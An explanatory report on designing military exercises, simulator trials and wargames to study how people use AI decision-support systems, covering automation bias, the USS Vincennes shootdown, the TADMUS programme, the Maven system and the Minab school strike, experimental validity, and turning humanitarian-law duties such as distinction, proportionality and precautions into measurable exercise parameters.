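# Using military exercises and simulations to study how people decide with AI

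## What these exercises study, and why

Armed forces run exercises, simulator trials and wargames partly to find out how people decide when they use AI decision-support systems. These programs give a person information, a classification or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Some pick out vehicles in drone video. Others rank targets or draft a course of action, a proposed plan for reaching a commander's aim.

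An operator watching a drone feed sees a figure step out of a doorway with something long in one hand. The software has drawn a box round the figure and labelled it "armed". In a few seconds the figure will disappear behind a wall. The operator can accept the label, zoom in, ask a colleague or wait, but every option except accepting takes time that a patrol round the corner may not have. Researchers use the term human-machine interaction for how people receive, question, use, override or ignore what a machine gives them, such as this label.

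If the object is a shovel, an operator who accepts the label and treats the figure as a fighter makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. If the object is a rifle but the software has drawn no box, an operator who has come to expect boxes and so overlooks the man makes an error of omission. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe these as the two typical forms of automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting the machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative, which here is the operator's own observation. Calibrated reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows.

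That last condition matters because an operator can accept a wrong label without being biased. Suppose the software labels 95 figures in 100 correctly, and the operator alone would manage 80. An operator who accepts every label makes five mistakes, which may kill somebody but do not by themselves show bias. The operator could have caught the mistake about the shovel if the blade was in plain view and they never looked, but not if the video was a grey smear. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know what the figure was really holding, what the operator could see, and what the operator would have decided with no label on the screen. Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

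### Kinds of event and their purposes

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario a facilitator presents. A wargame adds an opponent and rules, so that each decision changes the situation the players face next. In a simulator trial, operators at realistic consoles respond to scripted events, and what they do and when is logged. A command-post exercise involves a real headquarters staff with its own procedures and communications, while computers and role-players stand in for the troops. In a live exercise, real units move with real equipment against a mock enemy.

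Any of these can serve for training, an experiment or an evaluation, and the same event often serves for all three. Training is meant to improve people's performance, so an instructor who sees a trainee accept the label on the shovel stops the run and points to the blade. An experiment isolates a cause. Half the operators see the figure with the label and half without it, everything else stays the same, and nobody gets coaching until the last run is over. An evaluation determines whether a system is fit for use, so the software has to be the version that the force will field, with the same kinds of errors at the same rate.

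CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to treat the person and the machine as a single system within a given context. On that view, evaluating the software alone is not enough, so CSET recommends regular certification for units that use such systems and examinations for operators involved in lethal operations.

Using one exercise for several purposes saves money and staff time, but the purposes can interfere with each other. Coaching participants in the morning changes the behaviour that the experimenter wants to record in the afternoon. Seeded errors, which designers plant in the AI's output to see whether people catch them, may have to be far more frequent than natural ones for researchers to learn anything in a day. An evaluator who counted them would judge the software to be worse than it is.

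### USS Vincennes, 1988

Much of this research stems from a case that predates the present generation of AI. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. US Central Command, which commanded American forces in the region, ordered a formal inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty of its staff. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, used testimony and the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between first radar contact and missile impact, and the testimony did not match the tapes.

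| | What the Aegis tapes recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout; no Mode II | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, about 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending in the last minute, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its air corridor, 3.37 nautical miles off the centre line | Veering into an attack position |

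Both civilian and military aircraft can send Mode III, but only military aircraft send Mode II. The false Mode II reading probably came from an aircraft elsewhere. The ship's identification supervisor used a separate indicator that picked up signals from whatever spot he had set. He set it on the airliner at takeoff and left it there, over the joint civil and military airfield at Bandar Abbas, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the indicator could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced an F-14, others repeated it, and an operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large display used by the captain and his senior officers.

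That display could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it off their own consoles. One petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and the captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Another officer stood up and said that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one gun fouled and the ship heeling in a hard turn. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Navy medical officers suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an F-14 was attacking unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

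Later papers often shorten this story in ways that can mislead. Kahn and colleagues present it as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected the output, but the official record does not support that. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had "advertised" Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was following, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. An operator following standing procedure first identified the track as "unknown, assumed enemy". The system's data did fit an airliner, and Fogarty thought that a captain who had relied on those data alone "might not have engaged".

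So the crew had no machine verdict to reject. They believed one stray machine reading, overlooked accurate readings on their own consoles, and trusted one another most. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes everything they did, which is a reason to record in an exercise what each screen showed and what each person said aloud, as well as whether anyone fired.

### The TADMUS programme

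Fogarty recommended a study of stress among crews of warships with systems like Aegis. He also wanted training to include airliners, for example by flying some target drones on commercial flight profiles near simulated hostile ones. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, suggested building measures of human effectiveness into battle simulations.

Two disasters led the Navy to study the problem in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The captain of USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless, held fire, and lost sailors when it attacked. A year later, the Vincennes fired on an airliner. Simply teaching crews to be more cautious, or quicker to shoot, would have reduced one of these errors while making the other more likely.

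For TADMUS, Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando needed a warship's operations room that they could run repeatedly. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1993) describes the simulator they built, DEFTT, which was converted from an existing trainer for anti-submarine teams. Six networked computers reproduced six posts on an Aegis cruiser, including the captain, the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator. On the Vincennes, the false reports of descent had come from the tactical information coordinator's post. Teams worked through nine short scenarios.

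An experimenter at a control station scripted up to 150 ships and aircraft per scenario, and the station sent out their new positions every six seconds. Each team member saw what someone in that post would normally see. The experimenter could also display the ground truth, the designers' record of what was actually happening in the scenario, and could degrade chosen sensors. Staff played the voices on the radio, from the battle group commander to foreign pilots, and could add background noise to the circuits. The software timestamped each keystroke, and the recorders kept each voice channel separate.

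This let the researchers study whether trained and experienced naval officers show the biases that psychologists had found in other people, which the inquiry could only guess at. Hutchins and Duffy name confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, as a possible factor on the Vincennes. They also planned to test new displays, first in the laboratory and then at sea. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported that in baseline trials the systems then in use served even experienced decision makers poorly in tense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast. They built a prototype aid around the way such officers reason.

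A later study on the same simulator planned to compare eight six-person teams using the plain simulator with eight teams given the decision aid and training in its use. Any gain could therefore come from the aid or from the training. Five more teams used the aid without the training, but their job was to refine the procedure, and five is a small number. The US Air Force's DASH experiments now study related questions with command staffs working with AI.

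### Decision support in use in 2026

The most prominent system today is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon initiative and runs on Palantir software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an interface similar to the opening example. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone imagery and mark them with a yellow box. In the same program, a user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and order the strike. The system's language models also help analysts query data and develop courses of action.

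All US combatant commands, the military's top regional and functional headquarters, use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that a March 2026 memo made it a permanent, separately funded programme. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, but only by extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. Other forces have their own systems, such as Gospel and Lavender in Israel and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine, according to Kahn and colleagues.

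The best-known evidence for Maven comes from exercises. In the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon series of 2023–2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This result concerns output and staffing. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives do not measure judgement.

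The US military used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. It also cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

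AI's contribution to any particular strike is much harder to establish. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The detailed account of the causes comes from unnamed officials describing an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. They blame old intelligence, a compressed timetable, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the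 Minab school strike*.

How much AI is to blame is disputed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the officials' claim that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If the officials are right, headquarters staff made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as clearance. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). None of this shows that software chose on its own to attack a school. Defense One (2026) had already objected in March to simple accounts of the chatbot Claude directing operations, since Claude is one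 component of Maven.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Even if they do, a person can approve a strike without having real control over it, which here means the ability to understand, direct and stop the use of force. Witnesses made this point to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Nearly 60 governments have endorsed a declaration that urges training against automation bias, but there is little public evidence from the war on how staffs treat Maven's output.

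### Why combat records are not enough

Secrecy is the plainest reason. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported, and the Minab inquiry was still unpublished in late October 2026. Even the public version of the Vincennes report, which is unusually frank, has blanks where names, several findings and most of the rules of engagement should be. (Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force.)

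Even with full access, a researcher would have only one run of events. Crowe and Crist read the same inquiry, with its second-by-second timeline, and disagreed about whether the false reports of descent led the captain to fire. Crowe thought it unlikely, given everything else the captain believed. Crist thought that the last report "may have been pivotal". Researchers can't rerun the event without that report to see whether the captain would still fire, but they can run a simulated version with the report for some crews and without it for others. Combat records also overrepresent failures, because a wrongful strike leads to an inquiry, while an operator who correctly ignores a bad label may leave no record.

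The designers of an exercise set the ground truth in advance, whereas investigators of a real incident have to reconstruct it afterwards, sometimes against official statements. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been outside its normal air corridor and diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's findings, which put the aircraft inside the corridor and climbing. Witnesses' memories were also unreliable. One operator remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, and said that he could not get the number out of his mind. The ship's air control supervisor also remembered 7,800 feet, but at six miles. Fogarty traced the supervisor's figure to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

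## Choosing the question and the kind of event

Researchers can test the common worry that people will "rubber-stamp" whatever an AI decision-support system proposes only if they specify which people, what they are approving and what they would have decided without the AI. Counting how often people agree with the software is not enough, because they should agree with good software most of the time.

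### From a worry to a hypothesis

To test the worry, a researcher has to choose a population, a task, a comparison and an outcome. In the earlier example of the drone operator and the shovel, the population could be soldiers already qualified to read drone video, because a novice's mistakes might come from not knowing what a rifle looks like from above. Their task is to watch a short clip and report whether the figure in it is armed. For the comparison, some operators see an unarmed figure with a wrong "armed" label, and others see the same clip with no label. The outcome is the share of unarmed figures that operators report as armed.

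The outcome is hard to interpret without a comparison group that sees no label. If operators who see the wrong label report 60% of unarmed figures as armed, and operators who see no label report 55%, then the clips were hard to read and the label added only five percentage points. Without the second group, the 60% could suggest that operators were accepting the label without checking it.

People who worry about rubber-stamping usually have hurried operators in mind, so the researcher might also vary the time allowed. Suppose the results came out like this (the numbers are invented):

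| Time to decide | Errors with no label | Errors with a wrong label | Added by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| 6 seconds | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

Under time pressure, errors rise by 35 points on the labelled clips. Fifteen of those points appear even without a label, because six seconds is too short to see the figure properly. The other 20 are the label's additional effect on hurried operators. A researcher who looked only at the labelled clips might blame the AI for all 35.

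The written hypothesis could then read: "If qualified operators have six seconds instead of 20 to judge an unarmed figure, then a wrong 'armed' label will add more errors than it does at 20 seconds." The result counts against the hypothesis if the label adds at least as many errors at 20 seconds as at six. A full study would also include correct labels, because otherwise an operator who ignored the software would get the best score.

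The wording follows the pattern "if A, then B", which Richard Kass's *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008) recommends for military experiments. Slides from the US Army Test and Evaluation Command divide the check on a hypothesis into three parts: whether A occurred, whether B occurred, and whether A caused B. The first part needs checking even when the software displayed the label, because an operator who never looked at it did not receive the treatment.

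The best question also depends on who will use the answer. In the Australian Defence Force, an experiment's terms of reference should name the decision the results will inform, according to opanalytics.ca's *Background for the Basic and Advanced Analytic Wargaming Courses*. If a commander is considering a minimum viewing time before anyone may confirm a label, the comparison between six and 20 seconds is useful. If the decision is whether to buy the software, researchers should compare operators who have it with operators who don't, and keep the software's errors at their natural rate.

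### What each kind of event can show

The hypothesis above is about one person at one screen. In a headquarters, the operator's report may go to an analyst, a targeting officer and then a commander, each of whom may assume that someone earlier in the chain has checked the label. A study of single operators cannot reveal this. Kass calls whoever carries out a trial the experimental unit, and in a study of this problem the unit would be the whole headquarters. An exercise with 40 people in one headquarters therefore supplies only one unit.

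Besides the kinds of event already described, the table includes survey tasks, in which participants judge short written or pictured cases at a computer.

| Kind of event | A question it suits | Repetitions | Whom researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey task | Does a wrong label change what people report about an image? | Many cases per person, and many people | Individuals |
| Simulator trial | Do hurried operators follow wrong labels more often? | Many short runs | Individuals and small crews |
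| Tabletop exercise | Whom do officers expect to check a label? | A few cases a day | A group in discussion |
| Wargame | Do commanders keep to an AI's plan after the enemy does something unexpected? | Often only one game | Small command teams |
| Command-post exercise | Does anyone correct a wrong label on its way up to the commander? | A few cases per exercise | A whole headquarters |
| Live exercise | Do tired operators in the field still check labels? | Seldom more than one run | Real units and their commanders |

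Control generally falls from the top of the table to the bottom, while realism and cost rise. The tabletop exercise is an exception. It needs little more than a room and a facilitator, but the discussion is hard to control, and participants only describe what they would do.

A simulator trial is closer to military practice than a survey is, though Kass points out that people often play differently against a computer than against a human opponent. Researchers can also simulate both sides of a battle entirely by computer and rerun it as often as they like, but without human participants the simulation cannot show how people respond to advice.

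When players in a wargame fight the same campaign with the AI and then without it, so much else differs between the two games that researchers can seldom tell why the outcomes differed. Bakx and de Reus (2025), in *Wargaming in Future Force Design*, warn against drawing false lessons from a single run. They add that setting up, playing and analysing a game often takes too long to allow several repetitions, although simpler formats make repetition easier.

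Field experiments come closest to real operations, but they need a working prototype and operators who know how to use it. Designers of the other events can simulate software that nobody has built yet.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) brings together defence scientists from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2006 it published the *Guide for Understanding and Implementing Defense Experimentation*, known as GUIDEx. *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation*, by the Australian defence scientists Bowden and Williams (2013), calls GUIDEx the standard for judging experiments in their field. One of GUIDEx's 14 principles is that an experiment should meet four validity requirements.

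Kass, who co-wrote the guide, explains them with a two-day exercise. A unit searches for fleeting targets with its current sensors on the first day and new sensors on the second, and researchers compare the percentage of targets it detects each day.

The new capability has to be usable. If new sensors fail or their operators have had too little training, the exercise cannot show what the sensors could do. Kass considers it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new capability was not ready.

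Researchers must also be able to detect an effect. When visibility, targets and recording equipment vary from run to run, a real improvement can go undetected, especially with few observations.

If detections rise on the second day, the cause could be the new sensors or the unit's practice at finding these targets on the first day. Starting half the operators on the new sensors would have let the researchers tell the two explanations apart.

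The result also has to apply to real operations. It may not if the exercise's targets were trucks parked in the open that nobody was trying to hide.

A recent British study of AI advice met some of these requirements much better than others. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten participants to protect a simulated site by directing a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units. An assistant built on large language models suggested the next step and answered questions. Each participant completed four runs, one with the assistant and one without it at each of two levels of demand. The low-demand runs had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes, while the high-demand runs had 14 threats that could overlap.

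The design isolated the cause well. Every participant went through all four conditions, and the researchers varied the order to cancel out the effect of practice, though only roughly, since ten people do not divide evenly among four orders. In the runs without AI, the assistant's window stayed on the screen but did not update, so the layout was the same in every run.

The assistant did not measurably improve how participants dealt with threats or how fast they responded. This is weak evidence that such advice is useless, because ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants also engaged little with the assistant and found it distracting, so the study partly compared no advice with advice that people ignored. They were employees of CAE, the simulation company that ran the study, and none reported military experience, so a trained headquarters staff might have behaved differently.

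Internal validity is the ability to identify cause and effect within an experiment. External validity is how far the result holds outside it. GUIDEx counts the first three requirements as parts of internal validity, while Bowden and Williams use the term only for isolating the cause.

According to Kass, no single experiment can fully meet all four requirements, because meeting one makes the others harder to meet. In the drone study, researchers could show every operator the same clips in a quiet room. They could then detect a small effect and know what caused it, but the operators would not be making decisions while a patrol approached. If researchers let operators steer the camera, talk to the patrol and work a night shift, no two operators would see the same figure for the same length of time, so a small effect would be harder to detect and explain.

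Kass would favour internal validity when researchers expect a small effect and need to measure it precisely, and external validity when they expect a large effect and want to know whether it appears in the field. Small effects can matter a great deal in targeting. One extra wrong approval per 100 targets means ten per 1,000, but a live exercise with a dozen targets would probably be too small to reveal it.

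### Dividing the work among several events

Both GUIDEx and Kass therefore recommend a campaign of experiments, a planned series in which each event makes up for weaknesses in the others. A campaign could study the question about hurried operators in four events.

Researchers can begin with an inexpensive survey task, in which several hundred soldiers judge images on laptops, to find out which wrong labels mislead people at all. Kass accepts some false positives at this early stage because later events can identify them, but researchers may never retest an idea they drop too soon.

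Qualified operators then judge moving video in the simulator under time pressure while radio messages distract them. The researchers use this stage to test the written hypothesis and measure how many errors the label adds.

Researchers can use a command-post exercise to study what happens to those errors afterwards. On the USS Vincennes, one man mistakenly announced an F-14, and the error ended up as a tag on the captain's display. In an exercise, researchers can follow a wrong "armed" label through a headquarters and record whether anyone checks it against the video.

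A live exercise will probably have too few cases to estimate an error rate. But if operators in the simulator stopped zooming in when hurried, researchers can check whether operators in the field do the same.

Bowden and Williams usually begin with real events where they can, or with discussions and wargames. They then move to more controlled methods, and finally return to realistic ones to check the result. Starting with realistic methods makes it less likely that a laboratory study will leave out something important. The US Navy's TADMUS programme similarly moved from real incidents to a simulator.

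Running a series of events does not fix a weakness that they all share. In 2003 Australian analysts spent a year comparing ten combinations of mortars and artillery, using wargames, computer simulation and mathematical models. Their results changed several projects in the country's defence plan, but the whole analysis was based on one brigade's plan in one set of terrain. In another campaign, the analysts played a wargame in three types of terrain but used only the most dangerous one in the later stages. If every event in the drone series used clear daylight video, the researchers would learn nothing about how operators decide when the video shows grey smears at dusk, however many operators they tested.

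Kass also describes a shorter cycle called model-exercise-model. Researchers first simulate many versions of a battle on a computer, and then a real staff or unit plays out one of them. Afterwards, the researchers adjust the simulation to match what happened and rerun the versions there was no time to play. For the exercise, Kass recommends the scenario in which the new capability did best, reasoning that a capability that fails there would most likely fail elsewhere.

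That advice suits a study of whether an AI can help, but it is wrong for a study of whether people catch the AI's mistakes, because a scenario in which the software performs well gives them few mistakes to catch. The computer model cannot answer the second question on its own either, because someone has to enter how often people follow wrong advice from the AI, and that is the number the researchers are trying to find.

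### Adding research to a training exercise

A large training exercise already includes a complete headquarters working for days with its own equipment and procedures, which is what researchers find hardest to obtain. Vogt (2021) explains in *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)* that the US military traditionally kept training and research apart so that commanders and researchers could each design events for their own purposes. The Army combined the two in some events in the early 2000s. ALSSA, the military centre that published Vogt's article, reports that in 2018 the Army chose a training exercise, Orient Shield 19, and an experiment, Cyber Blitz 19, to pilot the combined format. This format is attractive because soldiers can practise their essential tasks while researchers evaluate new technology.

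Combined events have a mixed record. *Joint Training, Experimentation, and Assessment*, a US paper that reviews several of them, reports many compromises and conflicts, as well as unmet objectives. One likely reason is that each event has too many objectives. The National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) counted nearly 40 across nine US Navy fleet battle experiments, with three to eight major ones in each. GUIDEx has a separate principle stating that experiments during collective training need extra care in design.

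Training goals can make it impossible to compare how people decide with and without AI. A commander who has to prepare everyone for deployment may refuse to leave half the staff without the new AI. If the unit is struggling, the exercise controllers may ease the enemy's attacks so that people can keep learning, and the runs with and without AI then differ in difficulty as well.

Rank makes it hard to tell what individual officers think. Once a colonel has accepted the AI's plan, researchers can learn little from a captain's agreement about what the captain thinks of the AI. They can ask each officer to write down a judgement before the discussion starts, but this changes the headquarters' normal way of working, which they went there to observe.

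Schedules cause less obvious problems. When an exercise falls behind, the run without AI is the easiest to cancel, because only the researchers need it. If that run is kept but always comes first, the AI gets credit for improvement that came from a day's practice, as the new sensors did in Kass's example.

Many of the people involved also want the AI to succeed. An engineer from the supplier may restart the software or quietly correct its output, help that a unit at war might not have. Park writes in *Deconflicting Exercises* that participants often cannot tell an exercise from an experiment, and an operator who believes that superiors are grading the use of the new tool will probably use it more.

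A small study can still work under these conditions. Researchers could take operators out of the exercise one at a time for half an hour, show them the same clips in random order and withhold the scores from their commanders. This would let the researchers control the comparison while testing people who have the training and tiredness of a real exercise.

For the rest of the exercise, researchers can record what each screen showed and when people changed their minds. CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* cautions that exercise data can be incomplete or wrong, and that the capabilities shown may not match those in battle. These records are therefore more useful for finding questions to study in the simulator than for proving what the AI caused.

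### Four kinds of parameter

Before running any of these events, the designers have to write down the event's parameters, meaning everything they define in advance. There are four kinds of parameter, and time can be any of them. It is a fixed condition if every operator has six seconds to judge each figure, and a varied factor if some have six seconds and others have 20. It is a measured outcome if operators may take as long as they like and the researchers record how long they take. It is a stopping limit if the session ends after 90 minutes even when there are clips left to show.

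How designers set the viewing time determines what they can learn. If they fix it at six seconds, they cannot find out whether a longer look would help. If they let operators decide how long to look, they may find that slow answers are less accurate than quick ones and wrongly conclude that looking longer reduces accuracy, when operators had spent more time on the hardest clips. Varying the time at random avoids this mistake but requires more runs.

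## Turning legal duties into exercise parameters

A six-second viewing time can be a legal problem as well as an experimental setting. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to do everything feasible to check what they are about to attack. If the patrol in the drone scenario could safely have waited a minute, an operator who approved an attack after six seconds may have broken that rule even if the "armed" label was right. So before designers can score a decision, they have to work out what the law required at that moment.

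Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it. Customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as legally binding, contains the same core duties, but states disagree about some details. The exercise plan should therefore name the country whose obligations apply. It should also set out the rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law.

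### Distinction

Article 48 of the Protocol requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52(2) allows an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

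Software that recognises a rifle does not establish the legal status of the person carrying it. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel at which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called such output a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. The person could really be armed and still be a police officer. The exercise's ground truth should therefore list what each person or object is separately from its legal status, and give the times when that status changes. Designers can vary how ambiguous the evidence is and whether the software's label is correct. They should record the status each participant assigned and what the participant looked at first.

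Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when that person's status is in doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Designers need to settle the standard with a lawyer before the first run, because otherwise they may choose one that suits the results.

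### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty does not specify how much harm a given advantage can justify.

Participants who are told only that a target is "high value" cannot weigh the attack's expected advantage against the expected harm to civilians. They need to know what the attack is supposed to achieve, for example delaying an enemy column by six hours. They also need an estimate of how many civilians are nearby, and to know how old and how uncertain that estimate is. Designers can vary civilian presence during the run. For example, the software might report three people near the target from imagery taken an hour ago, while a school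 next door is about to let out. Participants should write down the harm and the advantage they expect before they decide, because people who know the result may misremember their forecasts.

Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer on the same panel, asked whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. In an exercise it is better to count them separately. If an attack on a real fighter also kills a bystander, the legal question is whether the expected harm was excessive. If the software mislabels a farmer as a fighter and the staff attack him, the question is whether they did enough to find out who he was. A single total of civilian deaths would not show which of these decisions the AI had affected.

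### Precautions in attack

The duties in Article 57 are the easiest to turn into observable behaviour. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give civilians effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. A later weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

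An exercise can test whether participants take a precaution only if the scenario makes that precaution possible. If an operator has no second sensor, no colleague to ask and no time to wait, a researcher learns little about verification when the operator accepts the AI's label, although the operator could still have declined to attack. Designers should therefore provide at least one other source of information, set how long it takes to consult, and record whether anyone uses it.

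The ICRC commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support, from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and added its own legal observations. In them, it warns that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources. It recommends that users be able to check an output against another source and have enough time to deliberate. The other source has to be independent. Two screens that draw on the same outdated database will agree even when the data is wrong, so a participant who compares them has not verified the output.

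The amount of time users need is unsettled. According to Woodcock, Davison wondered whether humanitarian law limits how fast decisions can be made with AI, and Klonowska pointed out that a user with one hour interacts with a system differently from a user with five. An exercise cannot settle the legal question, but researchers can use one to find the pace at which people stop making the checks the law requires.

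To test the duty to cancel an attack, designers need to introduce an event or message, called an inject, at a planned moment after approval, while the attack can still be stopped. They can vary how much time is left and who receives the inject. The record should show when the information reached someone with the authority to cancel, so that analysts can distinguish a communication failure, such as an analyst seeing children on a screen but being unable to reach the commander, from a commander's decision to continue after seeing them.

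Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. In an exercise, the adviser could sit in the room, answer a telephone shared with other units, or be unavailable for ten minutes. Researchers should log the question the adviser received and the evidence that came with it, because an adviser who sees only the software's summary may repeat an error in it and give that error more authority.

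All of this depends on a log of what the decider knew. The log should distinguish information that was somewhere in the headquarters, information that appeared on the decider's screen, and information the decider opened or mentioned. Because the log records individual mistakes, designers have to limit who may see it.

### A case from nomination to approval

Targeting can include designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target, often in a repeating cycle (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). An exercise could use the example in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) of a civilian bus that temporarily carried soldiers and then returned to purely civilian use before the strike.

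Suppose an enemy is sending reinforcements to a bridge. At 07:40 a drone films soldiers boarding a city bus. They get off at 09:00 and the bus returns to its normal route, but the drone has left by then. A liaison officer reports this at 09:20 in a database that the targeting software does not search. At 10:15 the software finds the bus parked at a terminus, next to a queue of people, and nominates it as a troop transport with 91% confidence. A second drone could be there in eight minutes.

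In the other version of the scenario, the soldiers are still on board and there is no liaison report. Each team plays one version without knowing which.

| Step | Legal question | Parameter | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software nominates the bus | Is it a military objective now? (Article 52(2)) | Whether the screen shows that the film of soldiers is from 07:40 | Whether the analyst opens the film and notices its age |
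| The analyst verifies the target | Has the staff done everything feasible to check? (Article 57(2)(a)(i)) | The second drone's arrival time; the report in the other database | Requests for the drone, database searches, time spent waiting |
| The staff estimate civilian harm | Would the expected harm be excessive? (Article 51(5)(b)) | The length of the queue and the age of the software's count | Written estimates before and after seeing the software's figure |
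| The staff choose a weapon and a time | Could they reduce the harm? (Article 57(2)(a)(ii)) | A smaller missile; an empty stretch of road ahead | Alternatives they raise and their reasons for rejecting them |
| The legal adviser reviews the file | Does the commander have legal advice if it is necessary? (Article 82) | Whether the adviser is in the room or on a shared telephone | Questions asked, evidence supplied, advice given |
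| The commander decides | Is the attack lawful on the information available? | The time before the bus leaves | The decision, the reasons and the facts the commander cites |
| New film arrives after approval | Must the commander cancel? (Article 57(2)(b)) | Minutes left before the missile can no longer be diverted | Who sees the film, and how long an order to cancel takes |

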